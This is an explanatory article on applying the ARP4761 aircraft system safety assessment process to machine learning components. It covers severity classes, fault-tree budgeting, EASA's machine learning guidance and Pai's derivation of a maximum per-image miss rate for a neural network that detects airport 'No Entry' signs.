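# Aircraft system safety assessment (ARP4761) applied to machine learning

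## How the preliminary and final safety assessments work

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes ARP4761, guidelines for assessing the safety of civil aircraft and their systems. Manufacturers use it to show a regulator that failures of a system such as a flight display or an engine controller will be rare enough given the harm they could cause. Large airliners must meet section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards, which has a European counterpart with the same number. Under this rule, a failure with catastrophic effects must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault, while failures with milder effects may occur more often. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to comply in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and counts ARP4761 as one of several valid methods.

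SAE's S-18 committee wrote ARP4761. According to Aerospace America, the committee dates to 1992, when aircraft were becoming more digital, each manufacturer demonstrated safety in its own way, and the FAA wanted a common method. The first edition came out in late 1996 with ARP4754, a companion on how to develop aircraft and systems. SAE revised the companion as ARP4754A in 2010, and the FAA recognised it the next year. SAE revised both documents on 20 December 2023. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) has 692 pages, compared with 331 in the old edition, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) replaced ARP4754A. According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a vendor's guide, ARP4761 grew because SAE added assessments of the whole aircraft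 that practitioners had been doing informally for years, newer methods such as model-based safety analysis, and more appendices.

A safety assessment starts with a hazard assessment, followed by a preliminary assessment of the design and a final assessment of the finished product. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), ARP4761A includes each step at two levels, the aircraft and the individual system. The rest of this section covers only the system level.

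### Failure conditions and their severity

Analysts carry out the functional hazard assessment (FHA) before the design is firm. They ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Each answer is a failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures. For example, an aircraft might use an electric motor to adjust the trim of the tailplane. If the motor stopped, the pilots would have to hold a steady force on the controls, and the analysts might call that major. If the motor ran to its end stop without a command, the pilots might be unable to keep the nose level, and the analysts would call that catastrophic. The analysts may count on the crew to reduce an effect only if they show that the pilots will notice the problem and have time to act.

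The severity of a failure condition determines how rare it must be and how rigorously engineers must develop whatever could cause it. The grade of rigour is called the development assurance level (DAL) and runs from E, the lowest, to A, the highest.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
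| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probabilities come from the FAA circular and match the European ones; the levels come from ARP4754. An average probability per flight hour is the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft fly. Each figure is qualified with "on the order of" because data on component failures are seldom precise. In practice, a calculated result may exceed a hazardous or catastrophic target by a factor of three. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor failure conditions.

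The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority started from a rate of one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Every step was a rough estimate. The FAA keeps the number because service experience with it has been acceptable, but warns that it is not an accident-rate goal and applies only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, a restriction that is important for software.

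### Splitting the target in the preliminary assessment

Once the targets are set, designers propose an architecture and analysts examine it in the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA). *Issues in the Conduct of PSSA* says the assessment's purpose is to help validate the proposed architecture and to allocate safety requirements to its components. The paper also reports that companies do not always understand this purpose, partly because of the worked example in the 1996 edition.

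The usual tool is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure condition and works down to the basic failures behind it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, an OR gate that any one of them is enough. Suppose the trim motor has a controller, a separate monitor that watches for false commands, and a relay with which the monitor can cut the power:

```
Trim motor runs away (target: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour)
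└── AND
    ├── Controller sends a false command
    └── OR
        ├── Monitor fails to detect it
        └── Relay fails to cut the power
```

For small probabilities and independent events, an AND gate multiplies and an OR gate, very nearly, adds. The probability of a runaway on one flight is therefore

P(runaway) = P(controller) × [P(monitor) + P(relay)].

If the average flight lasts two hours, the target is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. If controllers of this kind send false commands once in 100,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, that leaves 10⁻⁴ per flight for the monitor and the relay together. The analysts might give 6 × 10⁻⁵ to the monitor and 4 × 10⁻⁵ to the relay, which are rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Other splits would also satisfy the equation, and the choice depends on what suppliers can deliver. Each share becomes a quantitative safety objective for that part.

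The calculation assumes that someone, or the system itself, checks the monitor and the relay before every flight. If the relay is checked only every 100 hours, it can fail unnoticed, and the chance that it has failed reaches 2 × 10⁻³ by the end of that interval. The runaway probability then rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, twenty times the target. The relay's failure probability would also exceed a separate FAA limit for hidden failures of this sort, normally one in a thousand. The PSSA therefore produces a requirement for a pre-flight test as well as a set of numbers.

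### Putting in measured rates

Engineers then build the system, and in the system safety assessment (SSA) the analysts redo the calculation with evidence in place of budgets. The FAA wants failure rates that cover all causes during a component's mature life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, and it prefers the service record of the same or similar parts in a similar environment. Suppose the records give 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the controller, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the monitor and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the relay. Over two hours:

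P(runaway) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ × (4 × 10⁻⁵ + 6 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight,

or 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The relay is half as bad again as its budget allowed, but the monitor makes up the difference and the controller brings the total below the target. The manufacturer can revise the relay's requirement and record the reason. Had the total come out too high, it would need a better relay or a different architecture.

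In the SSA, analysts check the calculations and also confirm that the pre-flight test exists and works, that the crew gets the warnings assumed in the FHA, and that each part was developed to its assigned level.

### Why software has no failure rate

The controller in this example is a small computer, yet its rate in the tree covers only hardware, such as a chip that burns out or a joint that cracks. Software does not wear out. A program with a mistake in it goes wrong whenever the triggering inputs and internal state recur, and otherwise runs correctly for ever, so there is no steady hourly rate for a test bench to measure. The FAA builds this into its definitions. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended. A mistake in requirements, design or implementation is an error, which may cause failures but is not itself one. As Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety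 and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out, engineers have applied probability targets only to hardware items, in part because the software guidelines deliberately avoid the idea of a failure probability. (Pilots get similar treatment. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on their errors either.)

Engineers can find errors in a simple device by testing every state it can be in. Complex software has too many states for that, so regulators accept development assurance instead, which is planned, documented work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors. The development assurance level (DAL) determines how much of this work the developers must do. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, tests at level C must exercise every statement in the code. Level B also requires tests of every outcome of every decision, and level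 A adds proof that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The relation between this rigour and 10⁻⁹ is less clear than the table suggests. The level and the number are connected only in that both follow from the severity of the failure condition, so level A does not guarantee a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) once proposed to include the levels in its guidance as safety objectives, and its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records the objections. Airbus replied that assigning a level is not a safety objective. Boeing worried that readers would infer a link between a DAL and the probability of a failure. EASA held that "extremely improbable" translates, for development errors, into a level of confidence such as level A, but it withdrew the text.

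Errors can also invalidate the fault tree's calculation, because multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the events are independent. Suppose the controller and the monitor use the same routine to read the motor's position, and the routine contains an error. Both then go wrong together even though all the hardware works, and the figure of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is no longer valid. Engineers use common mode analysis to look for such shared causes behind each AND gate, including a common specification, the same code, a single power supply or the same maintenance mistake. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition. The trim system is therefore unacceptable without independence, even if its parts are highly reliable.

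### Different levels for independent parts

Where a manufacturer can show independence, ARP4754 lets it relax the rigour for some parts. If an error in one member of the design could by itself bring about a catastrophic failure condition, that member needs level A. If it takes errors in two or more independent members, ARP4754A offers a choice:

- One member has level A. The others have whatever level their own errors would warrant if nothing else went wrong, but never below C.
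- Two members have level B. Any further members follow the same rule as above, again with C as the floor.

An error in the trim system's monitor alone could at worst cut the power unnecessarily. The FHA classed the resulting loss of the trim motor as major, so the monitor could have level C if the controller had level A. The levels could also be swapped, which is attractive when the controller is complicated and the monitor simple, because the expensive work then goes into the smaller program. Alternatively, both could have level B. The level of an individual program or circuit is its item development assurance level (IDAL). The relay has little effect on the choice of levels, since EASA accepts that testing and analysis can give a fully checked electromechanical part confidence equivalent to level A.

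These options rest on engineering judgement, and no calculation shows that two members at level B provide the same assurance as one at level A. They also require the members to be developed independently. If two functions have separate requirements but share a piece of code, a single error in that code can defeat both, so the code stays at level A.

### Where a trained network does not fit

Suppose the system contains a neural network, such as one that recognises airport signs in camera images. Its processor can fail like any other, and its failure rate goes into the fault tree. Development at a high DAL gives good grounds for believing that the program running the network has no coding errors. Even without coding errors, the network can miss a sign, because it learned from a limited set of examples and will give wrong answers on some images unlike them.

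Pai observes that a network which no longer learns in service is deterministic, so the same image produces the same wrong answer every time. This makes the fault similar to a software error. But there may be no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find, and some wrong answers can remain even after the developers have followed the whole process. These errors also somewhat resemble random failures, because their frequency depends on how often the aircraft encounters the images that cause them. The hardware failure rate does not include them, and meeting a DAL by checking the code does not limit them. EASA's concept paper on machine learning lists adapting assurance methods to development errors in such systems as one of the main challenges, along with the uncertainties peculiar to the technology. Regulators have never required a quantitative safety objective for software, but Pai expects them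 to require one for learned components in addition to a DAL.

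## What EASA adds to the preliminary assessment

EASA has no binding rules for machine learning in aircraft yet. Its fullest account of how to assess a learned component is Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, published in March 2024. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes every decision, while a Level 2 system may decide and act but a person can override it. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still refer to it in a certification project, through a document called a Certification Review Item.

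EASA is still preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as its response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The NPA contains general standards, and a second proposal will apply them to individual fields of aviation.

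EASA is extending the concept paper. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from an explicit store of facts and rules) and Level 3 systems (those that work with little or no human supervision) (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments until 12 August, and the text is still a proposal (EASA, 2026).

SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to draft an industry standard, ARP6983, which will be numbered ED-324 in Europe. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 with EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At the time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to the slides SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target, with supporting reports due in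 mid-2027. The standard was still unpublished on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). EASA plans to draw on the standard for methods that Issue 02 leaves open.

### Objective SA-01

Issue 02 has one objective for the safety assessment before approval, SA-01, which says that the applicant should assess every system that contains AI and address whatever is particular to machine learning. EASA adds nine "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. To change the existing process as little as possible, EASA builds on ARP4754B and ARP4761. It also asks that the risk be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system. Most of the additions fall in the PSSA and concern the AI/ML constituent, which is one or more trained models with their pre-processing and post-processing.

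Suppose a taxiing aid reads airport signs through a camera and warns the crew before the aircraft enters a runway without clearance. Conventional software crops the images, a neural network finds and reads the signs, and then conventional software discards any sign that appears in only one image. The FHA classifies a missing warning as major because the pilots and the tower are also watching.

### The assurance level and its cap

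The analysts assign development assurance levels down to the constituent and list each function and item with its level and the failure condition that justifies it. Here the sign reader gets level C. The analysts can get the allocation wrong by overlooking a second system that uses the same output. For example, if the automatic brakes also responded to the sign reader, a false sign could stop the aircraft abruptly, and the analysts would have to consider that failure condition too.

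At first, EASA will not accept any constituent that contains items at IDAL A or B, or let applicants reduce the level of items within a constituent. It set this limit because it has little operational experience with its own guidance and because some of the difficult objectives that apply at the highest levels still lack a means of compliance. It will revisit the limit as experience grows. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposed rules (the NPA) also limit the criticality of AI systems initially and rule out learning in service.

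On a strict reading, this leaves only failure conditions classed as major, minor or without safety effect. The ARP4754 options for independent parts would allow more. For a catastrophic condition, a conventional channel at level A could be paired with a learned one at C, as with the trim motor's controller and monitor, but two channels at B would exceed the cap. The options for a hazardous condition are one level lower, so a conventional channel at B could be paired with a learned one at C, or both channels could be at C.

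Whether EASA would accept such a design depends on what its ban on reductions covers. If the ban covers only the items inside a constituent, a designer can still assign level C to the whole constituent because of the conventional channel. If it covers all credit for architecture, the learned model needs the level of the worst condition it contributes to, and it can't be used where it would contribute to hazardous or catastrophic conditions, even alongside a conventional channel. The wording fits the narrower reading slightly better, since EASA first describes allocation down to the constituent and then bans reductions for items within it. EASA's caution about its limited experience supports the broader reading. A manufacturer would have to settle this with EASA before committing to the design.

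Proposed Issue 03 may open another route. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, a system shown to make operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one level. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, could not take the level below a set floor and would need the judgement of an EASA board. Because this credit is based on a safety benefit rather than independence, it would also be new to the ARP4754 scheme.

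### Choosing metrics

Next, the engineers choose performance metrics for the constituent. EASA wants metrics that let the analysts estimate the probability of each failure mode that matters to safety. The engineers measure them on the trained model and again on the version that will run in the aircraft. This step produces a short list of metrics, each with a provisional threshold and tied to a failure mode.

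Overall accuracy is usually a poor metric. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 200 show signs marking a runway entrance. A network that misses 80 of those 200 and gets everything else right is 99.2% accurate, but it misses 40% of the signs the system is meant to detect.

### Inputs outside the domain

The measured performance holds only inside the network's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developers designed it for. The system around it has its own operational domain (OD). Inputs can fall outside either domain when a sensor degrades or operating conditions change. EASA expects some combination of three measures: monitoring that detects such inputs, functions that maintain the constituent's intended behaviour outside the ODD, and functions that keep the system safe outside the OD.

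If the taxiing aid must work at night but the network's ODD covers only daylight, the network is outside its ODD at night while the system is still inside its OD. Another part of the constituent must then perform the network's function, perhaps by combining a satellite position with an airport map. If the manufacturer has excluded snow-covered airports from the OD, the system cannot perform its function there, so it has to alert the crew, who then follow a procedure. EASA told Halldale that the NPA also addresses data from outside the intended domain.

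The engineers list the domain limits and define how to detect and respond to each departure. The list is poor if it includes conditions that no onboard equipment can measure, such as whether the lens is clean.

For a simple sensor, detection can mean comparing a reading with two limits, such as −40 and +50 °C. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, each between 0 and 255, and every possible image passes a range check on them, including a picture of fog or of random noise. Whether an image is usable depends on the pattern the numbers form together, and nobody can write down limits for that. Engineers describe the ODD in terms such as visibility, sun angle and distance to the sign. The monitor can calculate the sun's angle from the time, position and heading, but it can detect dirt on the lens only by analysing the image.

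For such cases EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, a program that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. Its output is also statistical, so it will pass some strange images and reject some good ones, and the safety assessment should cover both kinds of error. An image can also meet every listed limit and still be unlike the training data because the developers left a condition off the list, such as on-camera flicker from a new type of LED sign.

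The developers also need evidence that the network works throughout the ODD. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check the data in each. The paper describes completeness as a significant engineering hurdle. Ten parameters with five ranges each give almost ten million boxes, and the developers will have no images for many of them.

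### Two kinds of uncertainty

The engineers then list the sources of uncertainty that affect the constituent and classify each as epistemic or aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, either because the training data do not cover the whole ODD or because the ODD needs a better definition. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. EASA's examples are sensor noise, errors in data collection and wrong labels. Adding suitable data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty always remains.

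Responsibility for each source of uncertainty depends on its type. Learning assurance (EASA's requirements on data, training and model verification) covers epistemic uncertainty. Developers reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as is practical, and safety analysts assess how the remaining aleatory uncertainty affects the system. If the analysts calculate probabilities, they must account for this remainder conservatively, as they already do for imprecise hardware failure rates.

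Misclassifying a source of uncertainty can leave a fixable problem in place. If the network misreads signs at dusk and the team blames camera noise, the team may accept an error rate that more images taken at dusk would have lowered. EASA's own categories do not fully separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, since EASA counts wrong labels as aleatory although developers can find and correct many of them.

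### Failure modes

EASA asks for a taxonomy of the constituent's failures, the possible failure modes and the means of detecting each. For the sign reader, the list might begin like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | Possible means of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a sign | No warning before the runway | Airport map shows a sign at this position |
| Reports a sign that is not there | False warning, unnecessary stop | Map shows no sign; sign appears in only one image |
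| Misreads a sign | Warning for the wrong runway, or none | Text does not match the map |
| Gives no output, or gives it late | Loss of the function | Timer |

A poor list covers only the last row, loss of output, because that is the familiar way for a computer to fail. The failures in the other three rows are harder to detect because the output arrives on time and in the right format but is wrong.

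### From metrics to requirements

The analysts now convert the metrics into a probability for each failure mode. EASA wants a conservative estimate wherever the assessment has to be quantitative. For missed signs, the analysts need a documented calculation that converts errors per image into failures per flight hour, taking into account how many signs an aircraft passes in an hour. A common mistake is to treat successive images as independent. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next, so ten images of a sign are not ten independent chances to find it. EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

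The estimate also needs a margin, because networks usually do better on the data they learned from than on new data. EASA calls the error on the training data the in-sample error, E_in, and the expected error on new data the out-of-sample error, E_out. The generalisation gap is the difference, so

E_out = E_in + generalisation gap.

Developers cannot measure E_out exactly, so they estimate an upper bound on the gap between it and the error rate on the training data. They base the bound either on the complexity of the model or on its results on data held back from training. Bounds based on complexity are often useless for large networks, because they permit error rates above 100%. If the network misses 0.5% of signs in the training data and the gap is at most 0.3 percentage points, the analysts should assume that E_out is 0.8%. If the system can tolerate only 0.6%, the developers can constrain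 the training to get a tighter bound, or the designers can change the system.

Even a tight bound limits only the average error over all inputs. A network that misses 0.8% of signs overall may miss 10% at dusk, and an aircraft on an evening schedule would fly at dusk every day. EASA therefore suggests that developers study the high-error cases, find where they cluster in the ODD, and respond with a change to the architecture, an operating limitation or another mitigation.

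Post-processing changes the probabilities again. EASA expects it usually to improve performance or reduce the effect of the model's failures, but the benefit depends on the failure mode. When the taxiing aid discards signs that appear in only one image, it removes many false reports but also loses some real signs. The analysts therefore have to recalculate the probability of each failure mode separately.

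The analysts derive the safety requirements from these results. For the taxiing aid, these would include a maximum rate of missed signs with its margin, the error rates allowed for the ODD monitor, the parts that must be independent, and any limits on when the crew may use the system. "The network shall be 99% accurate" would be a poor requirement because it specifies neither the conditions nor the kind of error, so the analysts could not trace it to a failure condition.

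### Architectures around a learned component

The simplest architecture is a single channel, in which the constituent's output goes straight to the crew or to another system. It has few parts to fail and needs no logic to choose between outputs, but the constituent and its hardware alone must meet the whole quantitative safety objective. A single channel suits functions whose errors have little effect or are easy for the crew to catch. One plausible candidate is a system that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot, which is a use case in Issue 02.

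A monitor with a fallback lowers the demands on the network. In the taxiing aid, conventional software could compare each reading with an airport map and, when they disagree, issue warnings from the map and satellite position alone. A wrong reading would then reach the crew only if the monitor failed to catch it. Comparing a reading with a map is far simpler than reading a sign, so engineers can develop the monitor with established methods. But each false alarm from the monitor disables the camera function and leaves the crew with a cruder one. An outdated map can also cause both the monitor and the fallback to fail.

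Redundant channels do the same job in parallel, so the full function stays available when a camera or processor breaks, which a crude fallback cannot achieve. A disagreement between two channels reveals a fault but not which channel is wrong, whereas three channels allow a majority vote. Redundancy works well against independent hardware failures but less reliably against learned errors, because networks trained on similar images may fail on the same signs. EASA therefore asks applicants to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. A conventional second channel that uses a different sensor is less likely to fail at the same time as the network, and under the present cap it is the only kind of second channel that can have level A or B.

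## From a probability target to requirements on a neural network

In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues assessed a system much like the taxiing aid, in which a neural network detects airport signs. A year later, Pai revised their fault tree and used it to derive the maximum error rate allowed for the network. To Pai's knowledge, no one had systematically connected the two before.

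### The emergency braking system

A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead while the aircraft taxis. Pre-processing turns the video into a series of images, and a neural network trained on labelled pictures checks each one for a "No Entry" sign. These signs mark places an aircraft must not enter, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. Post-processing uses the network's outputs for twelve images to decide whether a sign is present. If so, a controller warns the crew through the flight warning system. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves braking out and treats the system as an aid to the pilots.

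The figure of twelve images depends on how fast the aircraft moves and how often the network produces an answer. The assessment assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), three seconds for the pilot to react, a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and detection from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to find the sign. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds is a rate of ten per second.

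The functional hazard assessment lists two failure conditions for the warning: loss without the crew knowing, and malfunction. Both are minor because the pilots look for the signs themselves and the system is only a backup in case they are distracted, so each has a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The FAA would not ask for a calculation at this severity, so the example is best read as a demonstration of the method on an easy case.

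### The revised fault tree

In simplified form, Pai's tree for a malfunction of the warning looks like this:

```
Warning malfunctions (target: 10⁻³ per flight hour)
└── OR
    ├── Flight warning system gives a wrong indication
    ├── Other random hardware failures
    └── Controller malfunctions
        └── AI/ML constituent gives a wrong answer
            └── OR
                ├── Confirms a sign that is not there
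                └── Fails to confirm a sign that is there
```

One of Pai's two main changes to the 2024 assessment was to reclassify a missing warning as a malfunction. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated it as a loss of the function and had counted only an unnecessary warning as a malfunction. But a warning can be missing while all the equipment works, because the network did not recognise the sign, and a self-test would then find no fault.

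The other change is to the post-processing, which the earlier assessment called tracking and made part of the controller. Pai places it inside the AI/ML constituent because its only job is to turn the network's separate outputs into one decision. The safety objective then applies to that decision, and the designers can choose how to divide the work between the network and the post-processing.

Pai kept the earlier budget, which allows the constituent to miss a sign with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. This is a tenth of the target for the whole malfunction, which is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over the example's average flight of four hours. The aircraft encounters two "No Entry" signs on an average flight, so the budget for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

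Pai labels this last figure "per flight", and in places "per taxi operation", but it should be "per sign", because it is a probability per flight divided by the number of signs per flight. The rest of the derivation also deals with one sign at a time. The error doesn't matter here, because the requirement Pai finally chooses would meet the target on either reading, but with a smaller margin it could put the result off by a factor of two.

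### From missed signs to missed images

The post-processing confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. Seven or more misses therefore mean that the system misses the sign. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses were independent, any particular pattern of i misses and 12 − i detections would have the probability pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. The number of such patterns is C(12, i), the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. Adding up the cases from seven misses to twelve gives the binomial formula:

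P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12.

If p = 0.1, each of the 792 ways to miss seven images out of twelve has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, and together they contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and nine or more add almost nothing, so the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. A miss rate of 0.124 would just meet the target. Pai chose 0.1 as the requirement, which leaves a margin.

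Dmitriev and colleagues had arrived at a more lenient pair of numbers, a miss rate of up to 0.19 with five detections enough to confirm a sign. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each is unlikely to produce the event. Twelve images and a miss rate of almost one in five do not fit that description. According to Pai, the earlier paper acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. The formula gives these results for the three cases:

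| Detections needed | Misses that lose the sign | Miss rate per image | Probability of missing a sign | Target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Just met |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Met |
| 5 | 8 or more | 0.19 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Exceeded by a factor of two |

The last result happens to equal the original budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴, but that budget was for a whole flight. With two signs per flight, the earlier design would miss one with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁴.

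The designers can trade the two parameters against each other. The formula allows a miss rate of about 0.17 if the post-processing requires five detections, but only about 0.08 if it requires seven. If missed signs were the only concern, the designers would always prefer the lower threshold, so they need another reason, such as reducing false alarms, to set it higher.

Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of twelve images by adding one standard deviation (1.04) to the average number of misses at p = 0.1 (1.2) and dividing the sum by twelve. The ratio makes more sense as a warning that something may have changed than as a strict limit. A network that exactly meets the requirement of 0.1 would miss three or more images, and so exceed the ratio, for about one sign in nine, although the post-processing would still confirm nearly all of those signs.

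### Where the probability comes from

In the derivation, a miss is a random event, even though a trained network always gives the same answer for the same image. The randomness comes from the images, because nobody knows in advance which ones the aircraft will encounter, and the network gets some of them wrong.

Suppose, for simplicity, that signs appear in only four conditions. Clear daylight accounts for 70% of images, overcast skies for 20%, low sun for 7% and heavy rain for 3%. If the network always finds the sign in the first two conditions and never in the other two, its failure probability is 7% + 3% = 10%. Pai's definition does the same for individual images. It adds up the probability of every input that the network gets wrong:

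P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x), over all inputs x,

where Pr(x) is how often input x occurs and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

This probability therefore depends on both the network and the conditions it operates in. At an airport where low sun accounts for 20% of images instead of 7%, and clear daylight for correspondingly less, the same network would fail 23% of the time. Pai wants the ODD to specify how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are allowed, and notes that the failure probability stays constant only as long as that mix does. A hardware part's failure rate is also valid only for a stated environment, but engineers know from decades of service records how heat or vibration changes it.

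Developers already estimate a closely related quantity, the expected error on new data, which EASA calls E_out and Pai calls the generalisation error. They score each answer with a loss function and average the scores, weighted by how often each input occurs. Under zero-one loss, a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer 0. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is simply the probability that it is 1. The generalisation error is then

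Σ 1(x) × Pr(x),

which is the failure probability again. Pai proves this for networks that choose between two answers, such as "sign" and "no sign". It means that the number in the safety analyst's fault tree and the number the developers try to reduce in training can be the same number. For the braking system, both must refer only to images that contain a sign. With another loss function, such as the squared distance between an estimated and a true position, the two no longer coincide.

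The requirements can now be traced from the aircraft down to the test results:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| AI/ML constituent | Misses a sign with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Post-processing | Confirms a sign after at least 6 detections in 12 images and rejects it after at least 7 misses |
| Network, on all inputs it could meet | Generalisation error of at most 0.124 |
| Network, on test data | Misses the sign in at most 10% of images that contain one |

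Pai first states the limit of 0.1 as a probability, which would set two different limits on the same quantity. The refined version resolves this by applying 0.1 to the test result. This limit is 0.024 lower than the other, and that margin allows for error in the developers' estimate of the generalisation error. The margin also determines how many test images they need.

### Whether a learned model belongs in a fault tree

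Pai's fault tree leaves out programming errors in the controller and the flight warning system, as ARP4761A recommends, but includes the network's errors. This departs from normal practice, because fault trees in ARP4761A cover hardware failures and a network's errors come from its development. A strict reading of the guidelines would leave them out too.

Pai's definition of failure probability would also work for ordinary software, so it does not by itself justify treating neural networks differently. A program with a mistake fails on some inputs, and in principle engineers could add up the probabilities of those inputs. They don't, because they expect to find and correct the mistakes, and those that remain are usually too rare and obscure to measure. Developers of a network expect errors to remain, and they can measure an error rate of one in ten with an ordinary test set. The case for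 treating the two differently is therefore practical, and it weakens as the permitted error rate gets smaller.

*Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message posted to a system safety mailing list in August 2023, reports that the people drafting ARP6983, the planned industry standard, have debated whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates at all. EASA has doubts about how probabilities relate to safety analysis, but it still asks for them when the assessment is quantitative.

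On that question EASA refers to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and other organisations in the DEEL research programme. Delseny and colleagues distinguish random errors, which vary unpredictably when a measurement is repeated, from systematic errors, which recur under the same conditions. ISO 26262, the car standard they use as an example, covers both kinds in hardware but only systematic errors in software. They argue that learned models have both kinds, so existing software standards do not fit them. They conclude that if standards recognised random errors in software, a model's acceptable error rate would belong in the system's specification, as it does for a hardware part.

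This supports Pai's practice, though for a different reason. The white paper attributes the randomness to training, since slightly different training data would have produced a slightly different network. Once training is over, however, there is only one network, and its errors are systematic. Pai attributes the randomness to the inputs, which fits a finished product better.

The white paper also warns that probabilities calculated for learned models can be very misleading if their assumptions fail, especially for rare events, which are the main concern of a safety assessment. It suggests comparing a model's uncertainty with the risk that the system can accept. Where the uncertainty is much larger, the designers need a safeguard that does not depend on the model. In the braking system, the permitted miss rate per image is 500 times the target per sign. Post-processing makes up the difference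 in the calculation, but it relies entirely on outputs from the same network. The only independent safeguard is the pilot, and the hazard assessment already relies on the pilot to justify classing the failure as minor.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) also assign a failure probability to a learned function, as Pai does. Their example in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* is an aircraft that lands with the help of a camera. Their illustrative hazard table classes a failure to detect the runway as major and allows it once in 10,000 approaches. They assign the detector both that probability and development assurance level C. They compare this approach to hardware qualification, where engineers test the performance of the whole part. By their reading, EASA regards the probability as necessary but not sufficient.

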